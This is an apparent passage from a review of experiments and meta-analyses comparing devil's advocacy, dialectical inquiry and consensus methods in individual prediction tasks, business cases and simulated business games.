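People can learn roughly how much weight to give each cue without any advice. Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, summarizes a 1965 experiment in which 57 people made 200 predictions from three cues. The best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the participants' predictions implied weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. Their predictions correlated at about 0.73 with the outcomes, compared with 0.83 for the best possible strategy. A critique or counterplan therefore has to improve on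 what people would have learned from the outcomes anyway.

Unlearning cue weights seems to be slower than learning them. In another experiment from 1965, 29 nurses took about 20 cases to rank three cues correctly. After 100 cases, the researchers swapped the weights of the most important cue and the worthless one. The nurses did not get the new ranking right until the third block of 20 cases. People who start with an expert's wrong weights may be similarly slow to unlearn them, although the nurses had learned their first weights from experience, not advice.

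A good critique could in principle speed this up. Holzworth also describes an experiment with 72 students in which some could compare how heavily they relied on each cue with how well that cue predicted the right answer. This comparison helped more than learning the right answer after each case. But these students received accurate information, which a critic can't supply without knowing how well each cue predicts.

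### Which kind of advice improved accuracy

In an early experiment that Simko describes, Cosier and colleagues gave 84 MBA students three sets of prediction problems, with advice programmed either to conflict or mostly to agree. The students found the conflicting advice more helpful, but it did not significantly affect the accuracy of their predictions. Participants' opinions of a challenge are therefore weak evidence that it works.

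Cosier's 1978 experiment compared the three kinds of planning advice on prediction accuracy. According to Chanin and Shapiro's summary of this experiment and others by the same group, readers given a counterplan (dialectical inquiry) predicted worse than, or at best as well as, readers given devil's advocacy or the expert's plan unchallenged. Chanin and Shapiro favored a dialectical method of their own, so they had no reason to exaggerate the counterplan's poor results.

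Schwenk and Cosier (1980), in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, gave the price-earnings task to 96 undergraduate business students, and the results favored the critique. This fitted their tentative argument that a critique sends readers back to the data, while two plans invite them to pick one. Researchers could test this explanation by working out from each person's predictions how much weight that person gave each cue. If the explanation is right, readers of a counterplan should cluster around the weights in one of the two plans, while readers of a critique should move away from the expert's weights and toward the true ones. Greater accuracy alone would not be enough evidence, because readers might have become more accurate simply by being more cautious.

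In 1980, Cosier compared the two methods again, using three levels of goal difficulty and three decision contexts. This time he found no significant overall difference between the methods. The context seemed to matter when people used dialectical inquiry, and so did the order in which they met the contexts. The advantage of a written critique over a written counterplan was evidently not large or dependable enough to appear in every experiment.

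Two years later Schwenk added a fourth treatment to the original three, in which students received both the critique and the counterplan. This made it possible to see what each document contributed:

| Treatment | Critique | Counterplan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert approach | No | No | Worse |
| Dialectical inquiry | No | Yes | Worse |
| Devil's advocacy | Yes | No | Better |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | Better |

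The two treatments that included a critique did better than the two that didn't, so the critique seems to have been what helped. Chanin and Shapiro objected that Cosier and Schwenk had reduced dialectical inquiry to two written proposals and left out the criticism that should pass between them. In their view, Schwenk's combined treatment only restored that missing part and was nothing new. If they are right, his result counts in favor of dialectical inquiry, at least in a fuller form. The experiment still suggests that offering an alternative plan is not a substitute for explaining what is wrong with the first one.

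For *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, Cosier, Ruble and Aplin had 108 undergraduates run a simulated shop that sold two products. Simko reports that the students made eight rounds of decisions about price, product mix, advertising and promotion, in one of three markets that followed different hidden rules. After the second round, they received an expert plan alone, a plan with a critique, a plan with a counterplan, or no planning advice. Those with a critique earned more than those with a counterplan or an unchallenged plan in all three markets, but they earned more than those with no advice in only two. This suggests that criticism may sometimes only cancel the harm from unhelpful advice.

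### Whether the task favored devil's advocacy

The experimenter chooses the true weights and writes both the expert's plan and the counterplan. These choices can determine which method looks better. In the example above, suppose the counterplan recommends weights of 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4. The table shows how far off three readers would be for the same company, ignoring random error. One uses the expert's weights, one uses the counterplan's, and the third uses weights halfway between them.

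| True weights | Correct prediction | Miss with expert's weights | Miss with counterplan's weights | Miss with halfway weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as expert's | 14.0 | 0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Same as counterplan's | 9.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Halfway between | 11.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

Suppose Schwenk and Cosier were right that two plans push readers to pick one, while a critique leaves them somewhere in the middle. Devil's advocacy then has an advantage when the researcher sets the correct answer halfway between the plans, and dialectical inquiry has it when the counterplan is correct and readers choose it. Even if the correct answer is equally often the original plan, the counterplan, or the midpoint, a reader in the middle misses by 1.6 points on average, and a reader who always picks the same plan misses by 2.4. A critique could therefore lead to smaller errors without teaching readers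 anything about the companies.

The true weights of the cues also affect how hard the task is. In a 1963 experiment that Holzworth summarizes, 80 undergraduates worked on eight versions of a three-cue task. They did worst when the weights differed slightly, a little better when the weights were equal, and much better when some cues mattered far more than others. A method of giving advice might look useless on an easy version because people could find the weights without it.

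Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, argued that biases in the prediction task had affected earlier findings. They pointed to the inconsistent results of previous experiments, and their own data suggested that reading order may matter. A person who reads the plan first and the counterplan last might give the counterplan extra weight because it is fresher in memory, or might judge it against the plan. If all participants read the documents in the same order, the researcher can't separate the effect of the counterplan's content from the effect of its position. Giving half the participants the counterplan first would solve this. The order can't be reversed for devil's advocacy, since a critique makes little sense before the plan it criticizes.

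These order effects are a serious problem, but they do not show that the true weights favored devil's advocacy. Showing that would require comparing the weights behind the outcomes with those in the plan and counterplan for each experiment. The indirect evidence is mixed. Cosier's 1980 finding that context mattered for dialectical inquiry fits the pattern in the table, where a counterplan's value depends on how close it is to the truth. But the critique beat the counterplan in all three of the simulated shop's markets, which one favorable set of market rules could not explain. Biased weights are a plausible but unproven explanation for some of the results favoring devil's advocacy.

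### Written and videotaped advice on a company case

In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, Schwenk had people propose strategies for a company described in a case, because strategic decisions rarely come with three cues and a correct answer. Some participants received the expert, devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry treatment, either in writing or on videotape, and a control group received no help.

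People who read the expert's report with a written critique came up with more strategic alternatives than those who read the report alone or with a counterplan. The critique also reduced the report's influence on people's final recommendations, but the counterplan did not. This gives some support to the idea that criticism reduces an expert's influence on readers, and the task was much more like real planning than predicting price-earnings ratios is.

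The results also depended on whether people read the material or watched it on video. People who received the written critique, the videotaped counterplan or the videotaped expert report produced fewer alternatives for functional areas, such as marketing or production, than people who had no help. No simple theory of reading versus watching predicts that combination. The critique may have drawn attention to the company's overall direction at the expense of departmental detail, but this would not explain why an unchallenged expert report on video had a similar effect.

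A company case also has no known right answer, so these measures are indirect. More alternatives are useful only if some of them are good, and a critique that weakens the influence of a sound report may leave the reader worse off. Participants who received either a critique or a counterplan were more satisfied with the process than those who received only the expert's report. But the counterplan did not reduce the expert's influence, which is another sign that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a challenge has changed anyone's mind.

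In Cosier and Aplin's experiment, charity planners received their case by mail and worked alone. The judges who rated the dialectical inquiry plans poorly also complained, according to Simko, of an "excessive lack of risk-taking." If the planners had simply picked one of the two opposed plans they read, they would have had no obvious reason to be so timid. Perhaps some could not resolve the contradiction and looked for a safe compromise, which they might not have done if they could have questioned the people behind each plan.

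### What the written treatments leave out

A major strength of these experiments is that everyone in a condition reads the same text. In a meeting, devil's advocates may differ in skill, and a finance director's objection may count for more than a trainee's. With a written critique, a difference between the readers who received it and those who did not must come from the text or from chance. The prediction task also has a correct answer, so researchers do not need judges to rate strategies.

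But it lists every relevant factor in advance. A reader may learn to give turnover more weight than liquidity, but cannot discover that the outcome depends on something nobody mentioned. In a 1982 reply to the experimenters, Mitroff described dialectical inquiry as a way for people to learn and to invent new alternatives through heated debate, rather than to choose the best item from a fixed list. The garden-center chain had the kind of problem he meant. Its plants were dying in the van, and its managers could not have discovered this by adjusting how much weight to give advertising, delivery fees and warehouse costs in a profit forecast.

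Written treatments also remove discussion, differences in status and the chance to question the critic. A reader can't ask for the evidence behind an unclear objection, and the critic can't press a good point that the reader dismisses. The experiments can't test whether assigning a critic gives people permission to voice doubts, because someone working alone has no boss who might take offense. A person who reads an AI system's argument alongside a written critique of it is in a similar position.

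How much the participants cared may matter too. In his 1980 experiment, Cosier found that goal difficulty affected decision quality only when he separated participants by how relevant and meaningful they found the goals. Fjermestad also concludes in his review that the effects of structured conflict depend on whether people take an active or a passive part. A student who reads a counterplan has no stake in either plan and faces no consequences for rejecting one. Chanin and Shapiro considered this kind of laboratory setting unsuitable for comparing methods based on conflict. In their own business game, they gave students what they called a vested interest by tying individual rewards to the team's decision and letting students try to persuade their teammates.

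## Experiments with groups deciding business cases and playing business games

Experiments with groups include the discussion that written critiques and counterplans leave out, so they are closer to the debate that Mitroff and Mason had in mind. Researchers give several small groups the same problem, tell each one which procedure to follow, and compare the decisions. These experiments need many participants because group members influence one another and each group produces only one decision. A study of a hundred people in groups of four has only twenty-five results to compare.

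In some of these experiments, the groups made plans for a company described in a written case, and judges rated the plans. In others, the groups ran a company in a computer game, and the researchers looked at how well the company did.

### The 1986 experiment on a business case

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of MBA students analyze a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) replicated the design with groups of four. Judges who taught and researched management then rated each group's final recommendations and, separately, the assumptions behind them. The students also filled in a questionnaire about their satisfaction, acceptance of the decision and desire to keep working with the same group.

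Rating assumptions separately was a good idea, because a group can make a sensible recommendation for a bad reason. For example, the garden-center chain might have customers collect orders from its shops just to spare them the delivery fee.

According to Simko, both conflict methods produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at bringing assumptions to light. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to continue with their groups and more accepting of their groups' decisions.

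The result for assumptions supports Mason's hypothesis that a rival plan makes assumptions visible. The procedure itself could also explain the result, since dialectical inquiry requires a group to negotiate a list of assumptions, which should give it a better list to show the judges. The reported advantage over devil's advocacy did not extend to the recommendations, so the better assumptions did not clearly improve the decision.

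The judges' ratings are also a weak point. Nobody carried out the plans, so judges could assess only how good they looked. A group that has just heard its plan attacked will probably answer the attack in its final version, and academics may give extra credit for that because their work involves criticizing arguments. Simko also objects that a case is over in a few hours, so the group never faces the consequences of its decision. Schweiger and Sandberg themselves acknowledged that using a case is also limiting because participants get all their information from one source. Real executives have to find out what information they need and where to get it.

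### Groups compared with their own members

A group might do well only because it has one very capable member and listens to her. Schweiger and Sandberg tested for this in 1989 with new data from the same experimental design. They compared the quality of each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work and with the best member's individual work.

The comparison with the best member is much more demanding. Suppose judges score four members' own recommendations at 3, 4, 5 and 7 out of 10, an average of 4.75. If the group then produces a recommendation worth 6, it has beaten its average member but would have done better to adopt the best member's plan unchanged. Only a score above 7 would show that the discussion added something none of them had alone. These were the results:

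| Procedure | Compared with the average member | Compared with the best member |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical inquiry | Better recommendations and assumptions | Better recommendations and assumptions |
| Devil's advocacy | Better recommendations and assumptions | Better recommendations only |
| Consensus | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The consensus result is more surprising, because even after discussion the groups did not do significantly better than their average member. The discussion may still have helped, since a modest gain can fail to reach significance when there are few groups. The success of the dialectical groups against their best members is, if anything, understated, because the best member's score is usually a little inflated. Judges' scores contain some luck, and the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one.

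Schweiger and Sandberg concluded that the conflict methods make better use of individual members' abilities. This explanation cannot apply to someone reading alone, who has no colleagues to draw on. That might help explain why written counterplans did so poorly in the experiments on individuals. But those experiments also used different tasks and measures, and usually compared the conflict methods with an unchallenged expert plan instead of consensus, so the difference between individuals and groups is only one of several possible reasons. Testing it requires comparing both methods on individuals and groups within one study, as Schwenk and Valacich (1994) did in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Individuals versus Groups*.

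Making better use of members' abilities is also different from pooling facts that only some members know. When every member reads the same case, there is no hidden profile to solve, so the conflict groups must have benefited from differences in how well members analyzed it. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether organized opposition would have brought out what only the garden-center chain's nursery head knew.

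### Middle managers and practice

The 1986 result came from MBA students, which left open whether it applied to executives. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison using middle managers who were advancing quickly in their careers and took part in strategic planning. Groups using either conflict method again made significantly better decisions than consensus groups. Their members reported reevaluating their own assumptions and recommendations more, but accepted their groups' decisions less.

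With managers, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did not differ. Dialectical inquiry had shown an advantage in assumptions with students, but managers may need less help seeing what a business plan assumes. The earlier advantage may also have been partly luck. Either way, this experiment gives an organization little reason to choose dialectical inquiry, the longer procedure.

The managers used their procedures more than once, so the experiment could measure the effect of practice. With experience, groups made better decisions, reexamined their ideas more, reacted more favorably and took less time. These improvements applied to the three approaches generally, so they don't show that the gap in acceptance closed. They suggest that one-off experiments underestimate all three procedures, because the participants are still learning the steps. A company that drops devil's advocacy after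 one slow, awkward attempt may be underestimating it for the same reason.

### When the two conflict methods gave different results

Other case experiments produced conflicting results about which form of opposition works better. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) gave a case problem to groups using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or the expert approach, communicating either face to face or by computer. The devil's advocacy groups developed and considered more alternatives than the other groups, and chose better recommendations.

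This result is closer to those for individuals than to those of 1986. Discussion alone was evidently not enough to give dialectical inquiry an advantage in this experiment. The larger number of alternatives in the devil's advocacy groups fits Schwenk and Cosier's explanation that people given two plans tend to pick one. Because the baseline was the expert approach, the experiment doesn't show whether a critic improves on a disciplined search for consensus.

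Valacich and Schwenk found that groups communicating by computer developed and considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. The computer groups were more satisfied with the process and equally satisfied with the outcome. People can type ideas at the same time, which would help them list alternatives, though it doesn't help them choose one.

Fjermestad's *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005) compared dialectical inquiry with a constructive form of consensus over repeated use, in groups whose members did not have to be online at the same time. The dialectical groups thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply, but their decisions were no more effective. They also needed significantly more meeting time and accepted their decisions less readily than the consensus groups did.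 Unlike the middle managers, Fjermestad's groups showed few effects of practice. Structured debate may be much less effective when members answer objections hours later.

The cognitive complexity of a group's members may also matter. This is, roughly, how many separate considerations a person distinguishes and combines when thinking about a problem. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994) classified participants as high or low in cognitive complexity and formed 25 groups whose members had the same classification. Each group used either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry on a complicated, loosely defined planning task.

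Stone and colleagues found that the devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical groups, the reverse of the 1986 finding, but took longer to produce their plans. Devil's advocacy groups made up of people low in complexity also wrote weaker recommendations than the other groups, and their members took part less equally. A counterplan may help people who find it hard to revise a plan from criticism alone.

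The 25 groups were spread over four combinations of method and complexity, with only about six in each, so this explanation needs more evidence. The experiment also had no comparison group without organized opposition, so it can't show whether people low in complexity would have done better with no critic.

### The Executive Game

Chanin and his colleagues thought a business game would avoid the problems of both the prediction task and the written case. In the Executive Game, a computer program developed by Henshaw and Jackson, up to nine firms compete to make and sell the same product. Each firm's team makes eight decisions per simulated quarter and receives a printout of the results before the next round. Twelve rounds cover three simulated years. The main aim is to have the highest return on investment, which is profit as a percentage of the money invested in the firm.

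Chanin and Shapiro used the game in 1982 with 200 senior business students in 51 teams. The dialectical teams earned an average return of 14.4 percent, compared with 12.2 percent for control teams that could organize themselves as they liked. The dialectical teams made about $1 million in profit, the devil's advocacy teams $808,000, and the control teams $438,000. The dialectical teams also sold more than the devil's advocacy teams and had lower costs per unit, $27.64 against $28.80, but the differences between the two methods were not consistently significant. On a test of how well students understood the game, the dialectical and devil's advocacy teams scored about the same, and both scored higher than the control teams.

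This evidence is weaker than the number of teams suggests, because Chanin and Shapiro assigned methods to whole class sections, two for each method. A more enthusiastic teacher, or a winning tactic that spread among friends, could help every team in a class. With two dialectical classes and two control classes, chance alone would put both dialectical classes ahead of both control classes one time in six. Treating the teams as independent makes that probability look much smaller.

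Competition between the firms also complicates the results. Chanin and Shapiro identify one of the game's six markets as dialectical and another as control, which suggests that some teams competed only against others using the same method. If so, profits may partly reflect how sharply the firms in each market cut prices, since good firms in a price war can earn less than mediocre but cautious ones.

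Chanin and Simko adapted the 1986 case experiment to the game. They ran sixteen groups of four students over a semester and eight groups of four experienced managers over a single day. They divided each set equally among dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, consensus and a control condition. Dialectical inquiry groups spent significantly more on factories and on research and development, which the researchers took as a sign of better long-term positioning.

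More investment isn't necessarily better, though, since a firm can invest in a factory it cannot fully use. Chanin and Simko had criticized the 1986 study for relying on judges and praised games for providing objective results, but interpreting the measure they chose requires judging how much investment was wise. Profit or return would have been a more natural choice.

Their samples were also too small to settle much. With four student groups per condition, a standard test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two methods only if the true difference was at least about 2.4 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 large. There were only two groups of managers per condition, so even if two methods were equally good, there was a one in six chance that both groups using the first would outscore both groups using the second. When an experiment this small does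 find a significant difference, the measured difference is probably larger than the true one.

Simko then ran three experiments with the same design, one each with undergraduates, MBA students and managers. Dialectical inquiry and his own variant, dialectical exchange, in which subgroups argue for each other's plans, both outperformed consensus. They performed about equally well, but members perceived significantly less conflict in the exchange groups. Using managers as well as students makes it less likely that the result depends on one kind of participant. However, all of these game studies came from a small group of connected researchers. Chanin was an author of the others and supervised Simko's dissertation, and he and Shapiro had developed the dialectical procedure that did so well in 1982. Replications by researchers with no method of their own to defend would be stronger evidence.

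### Whether structure or time explains the gains

In the 1982 game, the dialectical and devil's advocacy teams were more structured than the control teams and, unlike them, had formal departments. The control teams may therefore have earned lower profits because they were poorly organized rather than because they lacked a critic.

Chanin (1983), in *An Empirical Examination of Conflict- and Nonconflict-Oriented Problem-Solving Technologies*, made a better comparison. He set dialectical teams against teams using the nominal group technique, in which members work alone before they discuss and vote. Both procedures had definite steps, and every firm had a president and vice presidents. The time limits matched as well:

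| Stage | Dialectical teams | Nominal group teams |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting proposals | 12 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Discussion | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Reaching a decision | 6 minutes, by agreement | 15 minutes, by voting |
| Working out the final plan | 45 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Maximum total | 75 minutes | 75 minutes |

All six dialectical teams finished in the top half on return and rank, and all six nominal group teams finished in the bottom half. The teams competed in two markets, each with three teams of each kind, so both methods faced the same competition. If the methods had been equally good and the teams independent, the chance of this result would have been one in 400. But all the dialectical teams came from one class and all the nominal group teams from another. Chanin says he assigned students to the classes at random, which rules out some differences between them,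 but not the effects of a shared teacher or of tips shared within a class.

A questionnaire on how members handle conflict gave some support to the idea that opposition mattered. Chanin found that students who used dialectical inquiry scored higher on competing (7.8 against 5.6) and lower on avoiding conflict (4.0 against 5.4), but did not differ significantly on collaborating, compromising or accommodating. The procedure apparently changed how students dealt with disagreement, though this does not prove that the change produced the profits.

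*A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984) avoided the problem with class sections by assigning methods to individual teams at random. It divided 94 students into 24 teams, with two teams using each method in each of three markets. One method was a shortened version of Delphi, in which members never discussed the decision and received only a summary of one another's plans.

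| Method | Organized opposition | Teams in the top half | Average return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical | Yes | 6 of 6 | 16.1% |
| Devil's advocacy | Yes | 3 of 6 | 13.8% |
| Nominal group technique | No | 2 of 6 | 13.6% |
| Delphi | No | 1 of 6 | 9.4% |

Teams using devil's advocacy earned almost the same returns as teams using the nominal group technique, in which members write down their ideas, discuss them and vote, without an appointed critic. This is what one would expect if devil's advocacy had helped earlier teams mainly by getting them organized. With six teams per method, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but it does not support the view that criticism adds much to a well-run meeting.

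The dialectical teams' advantage is harder to explain by structure alone. They beat the nominal group teams by 2.5 percentage points, although the nominal group technique also starts from several proposals that members prepare separately. But the dialectical teams' proposals had to rest on conflicting assumptions, and members had to argue until they agreed on a joint set. Either the variety of assumptions or the argument about them could have produced the advantage. A researcher could separate the two by having some teams prepare plans under conflicting assumptions and then vote on them without arguing.

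Chanin and colleagues also overstated some of their results. They wrote that dialectical teams significantly outperformed devil's advocacy teams on all five measures, but the significance levels they reported for market share and net profit were 0.074 and 0.078, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. They also claimed that dialectical students understood the game better than everyone else, but only the difference from devil's advocacy was significant. The data do support their comparison of returns.

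Extra time might also explain the better results, but the evidence is mixed. In Stone and colleagues' experiment, the method that produced better assumptions was also slower, so the improvement might have come from thinking longer. But Fjermestad's dialectical groups took more time and did not make better decisions, and the middle managers made better decisions with practice while taking less time. Dialectical teams in the game also had no more meeting time than the nominal group teams they beat. They could still have spent more time preparing at home, because planning under unfamiliar assumptions is more work than planning under one's own.

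None of the experiments with written cases tested a structured procedure without opposition in quite this way. The best substitute is the consensus condition. If the 1986 consensus groups received instructions like those Simko later adapted from earlier experiments, they too wrote down assumptions, prepared individually and checked early agreement. Structure would then be a poor explanation for why the conflict groups did better, at least compared with the 1982 game, where control teams had no set procedure.

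### Decision quality and acceptance

The 1986 experiment seemed to show that an organization has to choose between a better decision and a group willing to support it. The result for middle managers pointed the same way. Other experiments found that dialectical inquiry made members more content than consensus did:

| Experiment | Setting | Members' reactions to dialectical inquiry, compared with consensus |
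|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986 | MBA students, written case | Lower satisfaction and acceptance |
| Schweiger and colleagues | Middle managers, repeated use | Lower acceptance |
| Chanin and Simko | Students and managers, business game | Higher satisfaction |
| Priem (1995), in *Structured Conflict and Consensus Outcomes in Group Decision-Making* | Groups discussing a managerial scenario | Higher acceptance and satisfaction |
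| *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* | Online groups | Lower acceptance |

Priem's experiment is the strongest of those that found a favorable reaction, because it had nineteen groups under each method. It tested whether encouraging people to express disagreement would leave them more united. Members of the dialectical groups agreed more about the decision, accepted it more as individuals and were more satisfied with the group. Priem argued that early agreement often leads to poor choices, while agreement at the end helps in carrying out the choice. A member who has had a chance to criticize a plan and has seen the group change it may have fewer private reservations than one who kept quiet to be polite.

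It's hard to say why the 1986 groups reacted differently. Some groups may agree on assumptions because they have resolved their differences, and others because they are running out of time. The tone of the debate may also matter. Chanin and Simko wrote that their participants found the debate exhilarating, and trying to beat other teams in a business game gives people a reason to enjoy arguing. Students who have to write counterarguments about an unfamiliar company may find the same procedure a chore. But even in the game, opposition did not always lead to more enjoyment. In the 1984 experiment, dialectical students gave 1.6 positive comments for every negative one, compared with 1.7 for nominal group students and 1.1 for devil's advocacy students.

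Field research also suggests that the type of conflict matters. Amason's *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) drew on two samples and found that conflict in top management teams had consistent but contradictory effects on decision quality, consensus and acceptance. As the title indicates, Amason resolved the paradox by separating useful conflict from harmful conflict. An experiment that records only how much conflict people felt could miss this difference, because disagreement about the task and personal hostility would both raise the score. Simko found that dialectical exchange worked as well with less perceived conflict, which suggests that some of the conflict in ordinary dialectical inquiry is unnecessary. In dialectical exchange, people have to argue for the other side's plan, which makes it harder to treat that side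 as an enemy.

Lower acceptance isn't always a drawback, since people who have examined a plan's weak assumptions have good reason to be less enthusiastic about it. High acceptance of a bad decision only makes the group carry it out more eagerly. The managers in the 1989 experiment reexamined their assumptions more and accepted their decisions less, and their lower acceptance could reflect justified doubt as easily as hurt feelings. A questionnaire could distinguish the two with separate questions about how likely members think the plan is to succeed and how hard they would work to carry it out.

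The existing measures of willingness to carry on have a more basic problem. Simko points out that students' answers about whether they want to continue with a group may reflect how they see one another as classmates or how they feel about the course, and that they know the group will break up at the end of term. Participants in the case experiments also never had to carry out their plans. Teams in the Executive Game did face the consequences of their decisions for several simulated years, but the game carried out each decision as soon as they submitted it, so a vice president who had lost the argument had no chance to stall.

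## Meta-analyses and reviews of the management experiments

Most experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry were too small to settle much on their own, and several contradicted one another. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies statistically, but this is difficult here because the experiments measured different outcomes, including errors in predicting a price-earnings ratio, judges' ratings of a plan, and a simulated firm's return on investment.

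### How different outcomes become one effect size

The usual solution is to convert each result to an effect size on a common scale. Cook and Leviton describe the approach of the statistician Gene Glass, who divided each study's result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and then averaged across studies. Creative Wisdom's *Meta-analysis and effect size* explains that Glass used the control group's standard deviation because the treatment could not have affected it. For devil's advocacy, the calculation is:

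effect size = (average with a critique − average without one) ÷ standard deviation without one

Here are three invented experiments:

| Measure | Without critique | With critique | Standard deviation without critique | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.5 | +0.4 |
| Judges' rating out of 10 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.5 | +0.8 |
| Return on investment | 12.4% | 12.0% | 4.0 points | −0.1 |

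A smaller prediction error is better, so the sign in the first row is reversed. The simple average is about 0.37. Analysts usually give larger experiments more weight, and if the second had three times as many participants as each of the others, the average would rise to 0.54. The spread from −0.1 to 0.8 could be chance, or critiques could help with some tasks and not others.

A meta-analysis can find an effect that an ordinary review misses. Suppose five experiments, each with 20 people per condition, all find an effect of 0.4. None of these results is statistically significant, so a reviewer who counts significant results will report five failures. Pooling the five results gives an average effect of 0.4 with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.7, which is fairly good evidence that the critique helps.

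Guzzo, Jackson and Katzell warn in *Meta-Analysis Analysis* that the analyst's decisions affect the conclusions. An especially important decision here is whether to average experiments that tested individuals with experiments that tested groups. Suppose a critique raises plan ratings by 0.6 points. If individuals' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect size is 0.4. If a group's rating were simply the average of four members' independent ratings, the standard deviation would be half as large, and the same 0.6 points would give an effect size of 0.8. Real groups are not that simple, but averaging the two kinds of experiment can make a method look more powerful in groups even when it has improved the plans by the same amount.

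### Schwenk's meta-analyses and the missing consensus groups

In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) tried to resolve the dispute among strategic management researchers. He argued that meta-analysis allows stronger inferences than a traditional review, and his conclusions differed from those of an earlier review of the same studies. Since the two reviews disagreed, the raw results were probably not very clear.

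Schwenk's second meta-analysis, published in 1990, examined how both methods affect decision-making. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite it as finding that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. This fits the experiments with written materials, in which a critique often reduced the harm from an expert's bad advice.

Dialectical inquiry's advantage over the expert approach is less certain. In 1995, Valacich and Schwenk summarized past research as showing that both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improved group performance compared with expert-based and no-conflict approaches. But individuals who read a counterplan had often done no better than those who read only the expert's plan, and sometimes worse. If both descriptions are right, a counterplan may be useful only when a group argues about it.

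This evidence does not show whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better than a well-run search for consensus. By 1990 researchers had published only a few experiments with consensus groups, and several of the later ones took place on computers.

Tung and Quaddus (2001), in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*, review three of these computer-supported experiments:

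- Tung (1992) found that groups using either conflict method produced more valid assumptions than consensus groups. Their members were also more satisfied with the process.
- Tung and Heminger (1993) found only that dialectical inquiry produced more valid assumptions than consensus.
- Lee and colleagues (1995) found no difference in assumptions, but better recommendations from both conflict methods. Members of consensus groups felt more attracted to their group than members of dialectical groups did.

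None of the three found a significant difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Tung and Quaddus then ran their own experiment with 37 groups of about five people, who worked on a budget task and a strategic planning task. They concluded that both conflict methods were superior to consensus. But their study examined the kind of conflict that arose, how members handled it and how productive they thought it was, so it is weak evidence that the decisions themselves were better.

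With these experiments included, the comparisons look like this:

| Comparison | Consensus groups involved? | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy and the expert approach | No | Devil's advocacy does better |
| Dialectical inquiry and the expert approach | No | Often better in groups, doubtful for individuals |
| Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry | No | Experiments lean toward devil's advocacy, but many find no difference |
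| Either conflict method and consensus | Yes | Usually higher-rated decisions, often lower acceptance |

The results in the last row rest mostly on judges' ratings. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) instead gave teams a hidden profile, so the task had a known best solution. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely, though they also had more emotional conflict. Because the task had a known best solution, the improvement can't simply reflect judges preferring plans that answer criticism. However, free discussion is a less demanding comparison than the consensus approach.

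### Why field cases and experiments point different ways

Fifty years after Mason's company study, Fjermestad reviewed 52 studies, including both field cases and experiments. The case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry, while the experiments favored devil's advocacy. Fjermestad also found that results depended on whether people took an active or passive part in the procedure, and identified leadership as missing from the experiments.

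The field and experimental findings conflict less than they seem to. The field researchers asked whether dialectical inquiry helped managers examine a messy problem, while the experimenters asked which of several methods produced better predictions or plans. Dialectical inquiry could help managers a good deal and still be no better than a devil's advocate. In 1982, Mitroff suggested that dialectical inquiry might be best for uncovering radically new alternatives, and experimentation best for choosing among alternatives once the set was reasonably complete.

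The field cases also had an advantage that laboratories rarely reproduced, which was that real opposition existed before the procedure began. According to Simko, when Mason arrived at his company he found two strongly opposed groups of top executives, with almost completely contrary views of how the business worked. Mason presented both sides himself and showed that every piece of a typical set of operating data could support either plan. An experimenter who tells students to reverse a list of assumptions is testing whether a group can create a useful disagreement that it does not already have. The procedure's success with an existing disagreement does not imply that it will succeed in creating one.

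Selection probably also made the field results look better. Mason and Mitroff wrote that their studies frequently began "at the point of disillusionment with traditional problem solving or planning technologies." Managers at that point are likely to welcome almost any new approach. Their next plan may also be better than the last whatever method they use, because an unusually bad result is usually followed by a better one. This bias adds to the one from consultants choosing which cases to write up.

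The lack of debate in the early experiments could explain why dialectical inquiry did badly against the expert approach. It explains the overall preference for devil's advocacy less convincingly, because restoring the debate did not reliably reverse the result. Dialectical teams did better than devil's advocacy teams in some of Chanin's business games, but elsewhere, groups that debated in full found no difference between the methods or did better with devil's advocacy. Active participation seems to remove a disadvantage of dialectical inquiry, but it does not make the method consistently better than devil's advocacy.

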